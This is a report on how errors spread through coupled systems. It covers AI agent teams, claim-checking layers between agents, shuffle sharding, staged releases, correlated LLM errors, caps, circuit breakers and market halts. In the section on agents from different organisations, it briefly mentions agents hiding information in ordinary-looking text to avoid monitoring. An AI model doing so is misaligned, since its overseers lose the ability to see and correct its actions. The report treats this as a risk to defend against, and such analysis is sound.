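They also traced individual claims from one answer to the next. About 55 percent of the changes corrected or weakened an unsupported claim, and 7 percent made one worse. Another 15 percent deleted a claim or spoiled a correct one. This may explain why factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769 in the longer chains even as unsupported claims became rarer, since an answer with fewer claims can also have fewer errors.

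The design makes it hard to tell whether the chain caused the improvement. Each model's average score exactly matches the scores for one position, so GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. Scores would have fallen along the chain if the later models simply made fewer unsupported claims, even if they corrected nothing. Running the models in every order would separate the two explanations. A single agent with access to retrieved documents also did fairly well, with a score of 0.33 and an accuracy of 0.798, which was higher than the three-agent chain's accuracy.

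These results can be reconciled with the near-total spread that Xie and colleagues found. In *Hallucination Cascade*, each agent answered a question about well-documented facts, so a later model could often recognise a mistake from what it had learned in training. An outdated notice about a data source is private information that no model could have learned that way. Teams of agents are probably much better at correcting errors about public facts than errors about their own project, which only an outside record can expose.

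### Predicting the damage from each agent's response

Yu and colleagues estimate how a team of agents will handle errors by measuring how each agent responds and combining the results, because testing the whole team with every possible error quickly becomes impractical. They run the same task twice, once normally and once with an added error. A separate language model compares the two runs and scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed.

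Suppose an error changes the first agent's input by 0.8. If that agent's output changes half as much as its input, and the next agent's output changes three quarters as much as its own input, the predicted change in the final answer is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.3. If the error also reaches the last agent by a second route, the method adds that route's contribution.

The full model tracks four kinds of error: wrong facts, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance. One kind can turn into another, so each agent has a four-by-four table instead of a single number. The table shows how each kind of error in the agent's input affects each kind in its output. A second table describes how the messages an agent receives combine to form its input. The researchers estimate both tables from one set of questions and then use them to make predictions for other questions.

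They tested the method on six team designs, each with three models: Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B. They checked whether it could rank situations by how strongly the final answer would change. The rank correlation between prediction and outcome averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A direct regression, which predicts the final change from the original error without following it through the team, averaged 0.47.

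Part of this advantage probably comes from information that the direct regression lacked. The new method took into account whether an error entered through one agent or through the shared input, while the regression used the same formula for both. The accuracy results show that the point of entry makes a large difference, so a fairer comparison would have given the regression this information too.

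The method is also much better at ranking situations than at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, only slightly lower than direct regression's 0.25 to 0.26. The rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten subject areas. The estimates became fairly stable after about 100 measurements per agent, but engineers would presumably have to measure again after changing the model or the instructions.

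A good ranking can help decide where to intervene. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues gave retrieved evidence to a single agent that their method selected. Teams with this evidence were on average 19 percentage points more accurate than teams without it, and they used 16 percent more tokens. The selected agent was not necessarily the weakest. The researchers planted no errors in this test, so the 19 points measure the value of extra information, not how well the method contains an error.

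Giving the same evidence to every agent is the more useful baseline. Giving it only to the selected agent used 40 to 45 percent fewer tokens. Compared with that baseline, accuracy was 4 points higher with one of the newer Qwen models, 2 points lower with the other, and more than 2 points lower with the oldest model.

The method can also help find a faulty agent. When the researchers disabled the first agent in a team, the method identified it as the source 77 percent of the time. Picking the agent whose output had changed most was right 43 percent of the time, because a fault often causes its largest changes in later agents. This was a small test with one artificial fault, always in the same place.

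### Stronger models

None of the agent models named in these studies is among the strongest available at the end of 2026. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the evidence is mixed on whether they also pass on fewer.

Greater accuracy did not protect the largest model that Yu and colleagues tested from bad information. With no planted errors, it was the most accurate in every team. When an error entered the shared input, its accuracy fell by 21 to 33 percentage points, at least as large a drop as the average for all three models. This doesn't prove that the largest model is more susceptible to errors, because a more accurate model has more correct answers to lose.

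Kim and colleagues found that stronger models did better in every kind of team, but the benefit of using a team shrank once a single agent could complete about 45 percent of the tasks. This was their most reliable result, and it correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and software task. Their statistical model also made reasonable predictions for newer models on web research, the only task they used for that check. If the pattern holds, better models will give people less reason to use teams for tasks that one agent can handle, and more of the remaining teams will work on tasks too large or too varied for one agent. However, the pattern concerns success rates and doesn't show how far an error would travel through such a team.

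### Checking claims between agents

One way to stop an error from spreading is to check each message before the next agent receives it. Xie and colleagues built a software layer that splits each message into separate claims and compares each claim with a record of those it has already confirmed. If a claim follows from the record, the layer passes it on. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer sends the message back to the agent that wrote it, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the layer removes the claim and passes on the rest of the message.

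Most new claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. In its fast mode, the layer labels these claims as unverified and passes them on. In its balanced mode, it also uses outside evidence to check the ones from coordinators and other influential agents. In its strict mode, it checks all of these claims, whichever agent they come from. The layer never adds an unverified claim to the confirmed record, so repetition alone cannot turn a claim into an accepted fact.

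The researchers tested the layer on three frameworks, with both plain and misleading messages, and compared it with three simpler protections.

| Protection | Final result free of the error | Usable and free of the error | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Routing rules limit who acts next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |
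| A guard checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Claim checking, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Claim checking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Claim checking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

The third column is the most informative. The guard and the routing rules kept the error out of most final results, but largely because the teams then produced nothing usable. Claim checking removed individual claims and let the rest of the work continue. Most of its benefit came from the fast mode. The strict mode prevented the error in another 5 percent of runs but used 2.7 times as many tokens.

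The figure of at least 89 percent is an average for each mode, and some combinations did worse. In LangGraph, the fast mode kept the error out of only 58 percent of results with one kind of misleading message, and all three modes kept it out of 77 percent with another.

Detecting an error did little good unless the layer also blocked it. When Xie and colleagues switched off the blocking but kept the checks, only 3 percent of results were free of the error, compared with 2 percent with no protection. This version also used more tokens than the others in the same test. When they kept the blocking but checked whole messages instead of separate claims, 40 percent of results were free of the error, though this share varied widely between runs.

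The layer needs a reliable source to check claims against. Xie and colleagues built their own knowledge base for the experiment, which a company might find hard to do for a new project. The layer also relied on small models, using GPT-4o-mini to split and verify claims and a version of DeBERTa to compare them. In a separate test, the comparison model wrongly accepted 2 percent of the claims that the evidence did not support. If a false claim entered the confirmed record, the layer would presumably start to reject correct claims that contradicted it.

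The checking layer also took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long to produce each usable result as agents that reviewed their own messages. This delay is acceptable for a report that someone will read the next day, but perhaps not for agents that respond to customers or trade in markets.

### Agents from different organisations

A company can put a checking layer between its own agents because it controls all of them. Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute, who wrote their framework for the national government, argue that the available controls depend on how much governance the agents share. They distinguish three situations.

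In some systems, one organisation governs every agent, as when an insurer runs its own system for processing claims. That organisation can inspect messages, change instructions or shut the whole system down. In other systems, several organisations share a platform, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. None of them can control the whole system, and their agents may have conflicting aims. Agents can also meet on the open internet with no central authority, where failures can affect whole populations of agents.

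A checking layer would become less effective at each stage. On a shared platform, the organisations would have to agree on who runs it and which claims count as confirmed. On the open internet, a company could check what reaches its own agents but could not send a false claim back to its author and expect a correction. The company would also find it hard to tell whether five agents that agree used separate sources or the same one.

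Several of the risks that Reid and colleagues list would weaken checks even within one organisation. Messages between agents may drift into forms that people cannot read, or agents may hide information in ordinary-looking text to avoid monitoring. Either would defeat a layer that works by splitting readable messages into claims. Messages may also multiply faster than people can review them, which would limit how far a company can rely on human approval of its agents' actions.

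How far errors spread also depends on the kind of work. Reid and colleagues point out that agents do well at software partly because programmers can run the code, so mistakes show up quickly. A legal opinion needs a qualified person to assess it, and there may be no correct answer to compare a long-term plan with, so early errors compound with every later step. Claim checking would probably be least reliable in these areas, because there is the least to check claims against.

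Reid and colleagues advise organisations to work out which of the three situations each system is in before deploying it, and to recognise the limits of their own control. Beyond those limits, protection depends on shared rules and public infrastructure, including standards for identifying agents, that no single company can provide. The researchers also found that nobody can currently act on some of the risks.

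## Loosening the coupling: slack, partitions and diversity

A layer that checks messages between agents can stop an error only if it detects it. Designers can also loosen the connections between parts, which often limits the damage from errors that nobody has detected yet. They can add slack, divide the system into partitions, release changes gradually, use parts that fail in different ways, or cap what any one part may do. Each measure has a drawback, usually slower operation or the need for spare capacity, and each lets some errors through.

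### Queues, stocks and delays

The gap between two cars is slack. In software, slack is often a queue. The sending program puts work in the queue and carries on, even if the receiving program is down, and the receiver does the work later. A stock of parts does the same for a factory. If the factory holds ten days' stock, its supplier can fail for nine days without stopping production. But the factory pays to store the parts, and if a batch is defective, workers may not find out until they reach it ten days later, with ten more days' worth of bad parts on the shelf.

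A queue also leaves a backlog to clear. *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, points out that a system needs twice its normal capacity to clear an hour's backlog in an hour. With 10 percent spare capacity, it would need ten hours. In another example from the guide, a customer sends ten times as much work as the system can handle for 30 minutes, and the system takes 300 minutes to process it.

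If work keeps arriving faster than the receiver can do it, a queue with no limit only postpones the failure. Suppose 100 requests arrive each second and a program answers 90, in order of arrival. After four and a half minutes, 2,700 requests are waiting and a new one will wait 30 seconds. If senders give up after 30 seconds, every request from then on fails, because the program reaches each one only after its sender has given up. If the queue were limited to 900 requests, the program would turn away a tenth of the senders and answer the rest within 10 seconds. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* warns against long backlogs for this reason.

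Amazon's engineers also move old messages to a separate queue, or discard them if a later update will replace them. Handling the newest messages first restores service quickly for new messages but delays the older ones further. This approach suits temperature readings but not bank transfers, where the order can matter.

A deliberate delay helps only if someone uses the time to check. A bank that holds large transfers for a day can cancel a mistaken one if the customer looks at the account that day, but it also delays every correct one by a day. In Tempe, Uber's software delayed braking by one second, but the delay had no benefit because the software did not alert the operator.

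### Cells and islands

A *partition* keeps a failure inside one portion of a system. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* uses the example of a service with eight servers. If every server can handle every customer, the service needs little spare capacity, because seven servers can share the work of one that breaks down. But if a customer sends a request that crashes any server that handles it, the service passes the request from one server to the next until all eight have crashed.

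The operator could instead split the servers into four separate pairs, or *cells*, and assign each customer to one. The bad request would then crash two servers and cut off a quarter of the customers. AWS does better by letting the pairs overlap, a method it calls *shuffle sharding*. Eight servers can form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. If the operator spreads customers evenly over all 28, a fault that disables one pair fully cuts off only the customers assigned to that pair, about 1 in 28. Another 12 pairs include one of the two failed servers, so their customers can still use the other server if their software retries. Customers on the remaining 15 pairs are unaffected.

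| Arrangement | Customers cut off by one customer's bad request | Extra load on each server that takes over when one breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| One pool of eight servers | 100% | 14% |
| Four separate pairs | 25% | 100% |
| 28 overlapping pairs | 3.6% | 14% |

Overlapping pairs also need less spare capacity than separate ones. In a separate pair, one server must take over all of its partner's work. With overlapping pairs, a broken server's customers are spread across the other seven. After a bad request disables two servers, each of the remaining six carries 29 percent more load. If the servers lack that much spare capacity, the overload could start the cascade that the partition was meant to prevent.

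Overlapping pairs have an advantage over separate pairs when faults follow a particular customer. When two servers fail at random, the average loss is the same for both designs, 1 in 28 customers. With separate pairs, that average reflects a 1 in 7 chance of losing a whole pair and with it a quarter of the customers. Overlapping pairs also protect less well against several bad customers at once. Two bad customers with no server in common disable four servers and cut off 6 of the 28 pairs, or 21 percent of customers.

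Isolation improves quickly as servers are added. AWS uses shuffle sharding for Route 53, which looks up the numerical addresses of websites. It assigns each website's domain to four of 2,048 virtual servers, which allows 730 billion combinations, and ensures that no two domains share more than two servers. An attacker who floods one domain's four servers therefore leaves every other domain with at least two. Shuffle sharding can leave some servers busier than others, according to Grafana's *Configure shuffle sharding*.

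Partitions fail when something still connects the cells. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) warns that requests between cells make the cells depend on each other, and that a complicated system for directing customers to cells can become the new weak point.

Power grids can also be split into *islands*. Operators or automatic switches open the lines between regions, and each region then runs on its own generators. An overload in one island can't shift onto lines in another, but each island has to balance supply and demand by itself. If an island has 900 megawatts of generation and 1,000 of demand, operators must quickly cut off a tenth of the demand, even if the region next door has 200 megawatts to spare. Splitting a grid therefore often means causing a small blackout to avoid a possible large one. It disrupts supply least where the opened lines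 were carrying little power. Because power flows change through the day, a boundary fixed in advance will sometimes be in the wrong place.

### Releasing changes in stages

Cells give little protection against a faulty change that reaches all of them at once. In a *staged release*, engineers apply a change to a small part of the system, watch for trouble and only then continue. Suppose a change breaks everything it reaches, and engineers notice and reverse it within ten minutes. If the first stage covers 1 percent of the system, the loss is at most that of a six-second outage of the whole system.

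Google released the code behind its outage of 12 June 2025 in stages, but this did not reveal the fault. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's notice, reproduces Google's own report. A program called Service Control checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within its quota. On 29 May engineers began adding a new quota check, region by region. The new code crashed if it met a blank field, but it ran only when a certain kind of policy record existed. No such record existed yet, so the staged release never tested the code.

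On 12 June a policy record with blank fields entered the database. Quotas apply worldwide, so the database copied the record to every region within seconds. Service Control read it and went into a crash loop. This was mainly a common-cause failure, because every region read the same record. The staged release covered the code but not the data that activated it.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, and within 40 minutes they had turned off the new check everywhere, using a switch they had already built. In the larger regions, the many copies of Service Control restarting together overloaded the database they depended on, and one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Customers waited about an hour for the first public notice because the system for posting it was also down. Google promised to copy such data gradually in future, even where the business wants it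 everywhere at once, and to let requests through if a check itself fails.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. Its bot detector uses machine learning to classify visitors as people or programs, based on features listed in a file. Software rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. Cloudflare (2025) reported that a change to database permissions caused duplicate entries in the file. The traffic software had reserved memory for at most 200 features. The file normally listed about 60, but the duplicates pushed it over the limit, and the newer version of the traffic software crashed instead of rejecting the file. Errors began at about 11:20 UTC, most traffic recovered by 14:30, and all services were back by 17:06.

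The database change was gradual. Some database servers had the new permissions and some didn't, so the software sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. The network recovered and then failed again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Staging the change gave almost no protection because the next step sent the resulting files to everyone, and it also made the fault harder to diagnose.

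In *Code Orange: Fail Small* (2025), Cloudflare said it would release configuration changes the way it already released software, first to employees' traffic and then to a growing share of customers, with automatic reversal if something looks wrong. It had exempted configuration so that it could respond to attackers within seconds, but concluded that changes rarely need that speed. Cloudflare also reviewed what each program does when a neighbouring one fails. With sensible defaults for such failures, the November fault would at worst have made bot detection less precise.

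Cloudflare announced in May that the work was complete (*Code Orange*, 2026). A program that receives an unreadable file now keeps using the last good one. If there is none, it either lets traffic through or blocks it, whichever does less harm for that product. Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers and updates the free customers' copies first. This reduces the total harm, but free customers bear more of the harm that remains.

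Cloudflare says that the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is plausible because the fault caused errors immediately. Staging helps much less with rare faults. If a fault affects one in 100,000 requests and the first stage handles 10,000, the fault has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in that stage. Some faults, like Google's, cannot appear until other data arrives.

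### When a change is urgent

Delaying a software patch can also be dangerous, because attackers can exploit the flaw until the patch arrives, and AI now finds flaws quickly. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that organisations were racing to patch flaws found by AI, and that the rush can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to such patching.

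Cloudflare's next outage, on 5 December 2025, shows how this can happen. The company had not yet finished the Fail Small work. To protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, its engineers increased the amount of data their security filter could examine and released the change in stages. According to Cloudflare (2025), an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger amount, so they turned it off through a system that reaches the whole network within seconds. The shutdown triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years in the older traffic software. Sites that accounted for 28 percent of Cloudflare's traffic failed for about 25 minutes.

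The urgent change went out in stages and did no harm, but a side change that nobody needed immediately caused the outage. This is only one case, but it suggests that emergencies may cause outages partly by leading people to make more small changes. Engineers in a hurry can also shorten the stages instead of skipping them. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the December change, so even a five-minute trial on 1 percent of traffic would probably have exposed the fault.

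Partitions can reduce the pressure to hurry. According to a post summarised in Cloudflare's *Bot Management* blog section, the architecture around a flaw matters more than how fast the flaw is patched. If an attacker who exploits the flaw can reach very little, engineers can take an hour to test the patch.

### Different programs, same mistakes

Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software at the time, and they failed differently. In November the older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. In December only the older version crashed. Engineers have long tried to produce such differences through *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes the majority answer. If each of three programs is wrong in one case in 1,000, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about three cases in a million.

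In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decided, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and every one was right more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the number their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent (about 126). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

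Students at the two universities made some of the same mistakes, though they had not copied from each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are simply harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They tested only one small program, and they concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

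N-version programming was rarely worth its cost outside safety-critical systems, because several versions cost several times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have greatly reduced this cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment on students' programs, this time using 23 AI models and three programming languages. Of the resulting 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests. At least two of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. The ratio of 429 to 115 is a poor guide to whether AI programs fail more independently than students' programs, because one very bad program accounts for most of the 115.

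Using a different coding agent helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 55 percent of pairs from different agents and 65 percent of pairs from the same agent. Many programs made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they measured the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

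Majority voting still cut average failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three. But more than half of the 387 came from the one bad program, which any two better programs can outvote. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and almost a third of the groups still failed on some inputs, usually about 419.

Adding more versions doesn't solve this. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that groups of five programs achieved 44 percent of the improvement expected from independent programs, compared with 43 percent for groups of three. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30 percent. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) found that the benefit also depends on the specification,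 the programming language and how the model generates the code.

Shared errors limit how far majority voting can reduce the error rate. Suppose three models are each wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If half of each model's errors are on questions that all of them get wrong, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8 percent of the time, and adding more such models can't bring that below 5 percent.

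### How alike language models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models pick the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong agreed 60 percent of the time, while random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so the models designers would most like to combine are often the least independent.

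Two models can share wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict simply because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* therefore compares each pair's agreement with how often other models choose the same wrong answer to the same question. This baseline is better for judging whether two models are unusually alike. However, in a system that relies on a vote, a shared error does the same damage whether it comes from similar training or a misleading question.

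*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken voting. When models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model correctly answered 98.4 percent of the questions, but counting votes could not identify which one.

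Shared errors can also affect organisations that have no connection with each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random rankings would have left out only 0.3 percent. Some of this difference may reflect applicants who suited the job badly, but an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other employers to try.

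Designers should therefore choose models by comparing their mistakes. Company names may be a poor guide because models from different companies can have overlapping training data or a common base, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using a checker from a different model family did not make its errors more independent. The paper also tested six arrangements that added a second stage of checking. The one whose errors overlapped least with those of the single model it replaced gained 10 points, and the one with the most overlap gained 3. Six arrangements are too few to establish a rule, but *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) also found that models that fail together gain less from voting.

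Two different programs can be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed. This works without determining which program is right, but it needs a safe state to fall back on and misses any mistake that both programs make.

### Capping what one system can do

A cap limits the damage from an error but doesn't prevent the error. Suppose a company lets an AI agent issue refunds of up to $100 each, at most 20 an hour. If the agent goes wrong and someone stops it three hours later, the loss is at most $100 × 20 × 3 = $6,000. The company can reduce that maximum by lowering either limit or by stopping the agent sooner. It could also limit the agent's reach, for example to customers in one country. In a staged release, operators cap the reach of a change and raise the cap as the change proves reliable.

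Caps can also stop one slow part from exhausting a shared system. The number of tasks in progress equals their arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes. In an example from AWS, a server that receives 100 messages a second and spends a tenth of a second on each has 10 in progress. If a database that one customer uses slows down and each message takes 10 seconds, the number rises to 1,000, which may leave no capacity for other customers' messages. AWS therefore limits how many tasks each customer can have in progress, as well as how fast each can send them.

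Caps also block legitimate surges, so operators raise them as normal use grows. AWS adjusts some of its limits automatically, but with automatic adjustment, an error that grows slowly enough could raise its own cap. Caps on individual agents also don't limit their combined effect. A hundred refund agents that share a mistake could lose $600,000 in three hours while each stays within its limit, so the company also needs a cap on the total.

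What a system does when it reaches a cap matters as much as where the cap is set. Cloudflare's limit of 200 features kept memory use under control, but the software crashed when a file exceeded it. An agent that stops abruptly halfway through a task can do just as much harm. If it reaches its limit after withdrawing money from one account but before paying it into another, the cap has caused a new error.

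## Automatic interruption points: where to put them and when they should act

A cap on refunds limits how much a faulty agent can lose in an hour, but the total loss also depends on how long the agent keeps running. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) used the term *damage potential* for the damage an autonomous system could do between the time it starts to fail and the time a person can correct it. Damage potential depends on the length of that interval and on the hazard of the task, including its surroundings. A self-driving car, for example, can do more harm on a crowded street than on a closed track.

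Scharre was mainly concerned with weapons that would choose their own targets. For these he added how fast the weapon attacks, how far it can travel and how much ammunition it carries. He also advised militaries to add up the potential damage from all weapons of the same type in use at once, because a software flaw in one is probably in the others too.

Damage potential doesn't account for how likely a failure is, so better sensors and testing don't reduce it. It rises if engineers use those improvements to run the system faster.

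### Counting the minutes

For a system that does damage at a steady rate, the measure becomes a multiplication:

damage = damage rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose a shop's pricing program starts selling goods below cost and loses $1,000 a minute. Staff take 20 minutes to notice, 30 to agree to shut it down and 10 to do so, so the shop loses $60,000. A better alarm that cuts detection to 2 minutes lowers the loss only to $42,000, because staff still need 40 minutes to agree and act. If software can also stop the program as soon as the alarm goes off, the loss is $2,000.

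Responding quickly matters more when damage grows exponentially than when it accumulates at a steady rate. If damage doubles at a fixed interval, acting one interval sooner halves it, however long the whole response takes. Suppose one corrupted record spreads between databases and the number of bad records doubles every five minutes. There are 64 bad records after half an hour, 2,048 after 55 minutes and 4,096 after an hour. Cutting the response time from an hour to half an hour therefore prevents 98 percent of the damage, compared with 50 percent if the damage accumulated at a steady rate.

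The doubling time follows from the propagation ratio. If each failure causes 1.5 others on average and each step takes a minute, the number of new failures doubles about every 1.7 minutes. Growth slows once few healthy parts are left, so saving a minute at that stage helps much less than saving one early on.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described what happened in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

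Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved the counting function elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused the signal that had switched Power Peg on.

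When orders carrying that signal arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders without counting what it had bought or sold. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had installed the new code in stages over several days, but the input that activated the fault arrived only later, as with Google's quota check.

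Knight had some protection at nearly every point, but none of it could stop the router.

| Point | What Knight had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the code | One technician | A second person to check all eight servers |
| Before the market opened | 97 automatic e-mails, from 8:01 a.m., with the error "Power Peg disabled" | An alert that someone had to answer |
| At the router | Checks on orders before they reached it | A comparison of orders leaving it with orders entering it |
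| As the shares piled up | A $2 million limit on the account that received them | An automatic link between the limit and the router |
| After staff noticed | Technicians looking for the cause | A rule for when to disconnect from the market |

The unused $2 million limit was probably the most expensive omission. Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. The positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit would have tripped after about one second. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its positions. The same percentage of $2 million is $140,000, though the real loss would have been somewhat higher because some orders would already have been on their way. A hard limit might also have tripped needlessly on ordinary days, because the account held positions from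 several other sources.

Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, although their monitoring tool sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff seem to have spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router stayed connected, and one attempted repair made things worse. They would have lost much less money by disconnecting the router first and diagnosing the fault afterwards.

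Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices. The firm changed that system but, according to the SEC, did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### How a software circuit breaker works

A software *circuit breaker* is an interruption point that needs no human decision. It sits between a program and a service the program calls and, like the electrical device it is named after, cuts the connection when something goes wrong. It has three states.

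A circuit breaker is normally *closed*, letting a program's requests through to a service while counting how many fail. If too many fail, for example half of the last 20, the breaker becomes *open*. It then stops sending requests to the failing service and immediately returns an error or a substitute, such as a saved answer. After a set time, perhaps 30 seconds, the breaker becomes *half-open* and lets one trial request through. It closes if that request succeeds; otherwise it reopens and the wait starts over.

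Suppose a web shop sends 50 requests a second to a service that has stopped responding, and waits 10 seconds before giving up on each. Without a circuit breaker, 500 requests are soon waiting, and the shop may run out of memory and fail too. A breaker would trip a little over 10 seconds after the trouble starts, because the first requests still take 10 seconds to fail. The service would then receive one trial request about every 40 seconds instead of 2,000, which gives it a chance to recover. A shorter timeout would trip the breaker sooner, but it would also cut off more slow requests that would have succeeded and count them as failures.

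A breaker of this kind reacts only to failures the calling program can recognise. It would not have tripped at Knight, because the exchanges accepted the orders and carried them out. To catch an action that succeeds but should not have happened, a breaker has to measure something else, such as the ratio of shares traded to shares customers ordered.

### Halts in stock markets

Stock exchanges use breakers triggered by price changes. In the United States, all stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. Neither halt can happen more than once a day or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. According to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), individual stocks also have price bands around their average price over the previous five minutes, and trading in a stock can pause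 if its price moves outside its band.

Many of these rules date from the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index dropped about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., then rebounded within minutes. Some securities traded for one cent. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021) explains that the market-wide breaker did not trigger because its first threshold was then 10 percent, and that halt was not available after 2:30 p.m. anyway.

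A smaller breaker did trip at about 2:45, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in its main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds after the price rapidly fell 5 percent. In a presentation, the two US market regulators, the SEC and CFTC (2010), dated the start of the rebound to this pause. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), went further and said the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, which ultimately led to the recovery.

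CME was judging its own breaker, and a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause. Still, the explanation is plausible, because five seconds is too short for most people to reconsider a trade but very long for a trading program. The pause may have worked mainly by giving other machines time to place buy orders. An advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

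The pause covered only futures. The CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* treats the shortage of buyers and sellers in individual stocks as a separate crisis. In June 2010 the SEC approved the first circuit breakers for individual stocks, which stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Price bands later replaced these breakers. In 2012 regulators also approved the current thresholds for market-wide halts, which are 7, 13 and 20 percent.

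### The halts of March 2020

The new market-wide breaker first tripped in March 2020, when fear of Covid-19 caused four halts in eight trading days, all at the 7 percent threshold.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

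The MWCB Working Group, made up of the exchanges and their regulatory body, with advisers from large trading firms, concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Quoted prices fluctuated less after trading resumed, and every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes after each halt ended.

This is fairly weak evidence that the halts reduced volatility. Three of them came within six minutes of the market opening, when prices are usually most volatile, so volatility would probably have declined during the morning anyway. The index also fell further after every halt, so the halts did not stop the falls. That does not mean they failed if the news justified lower prices, because a halt is meant to give people time to think.

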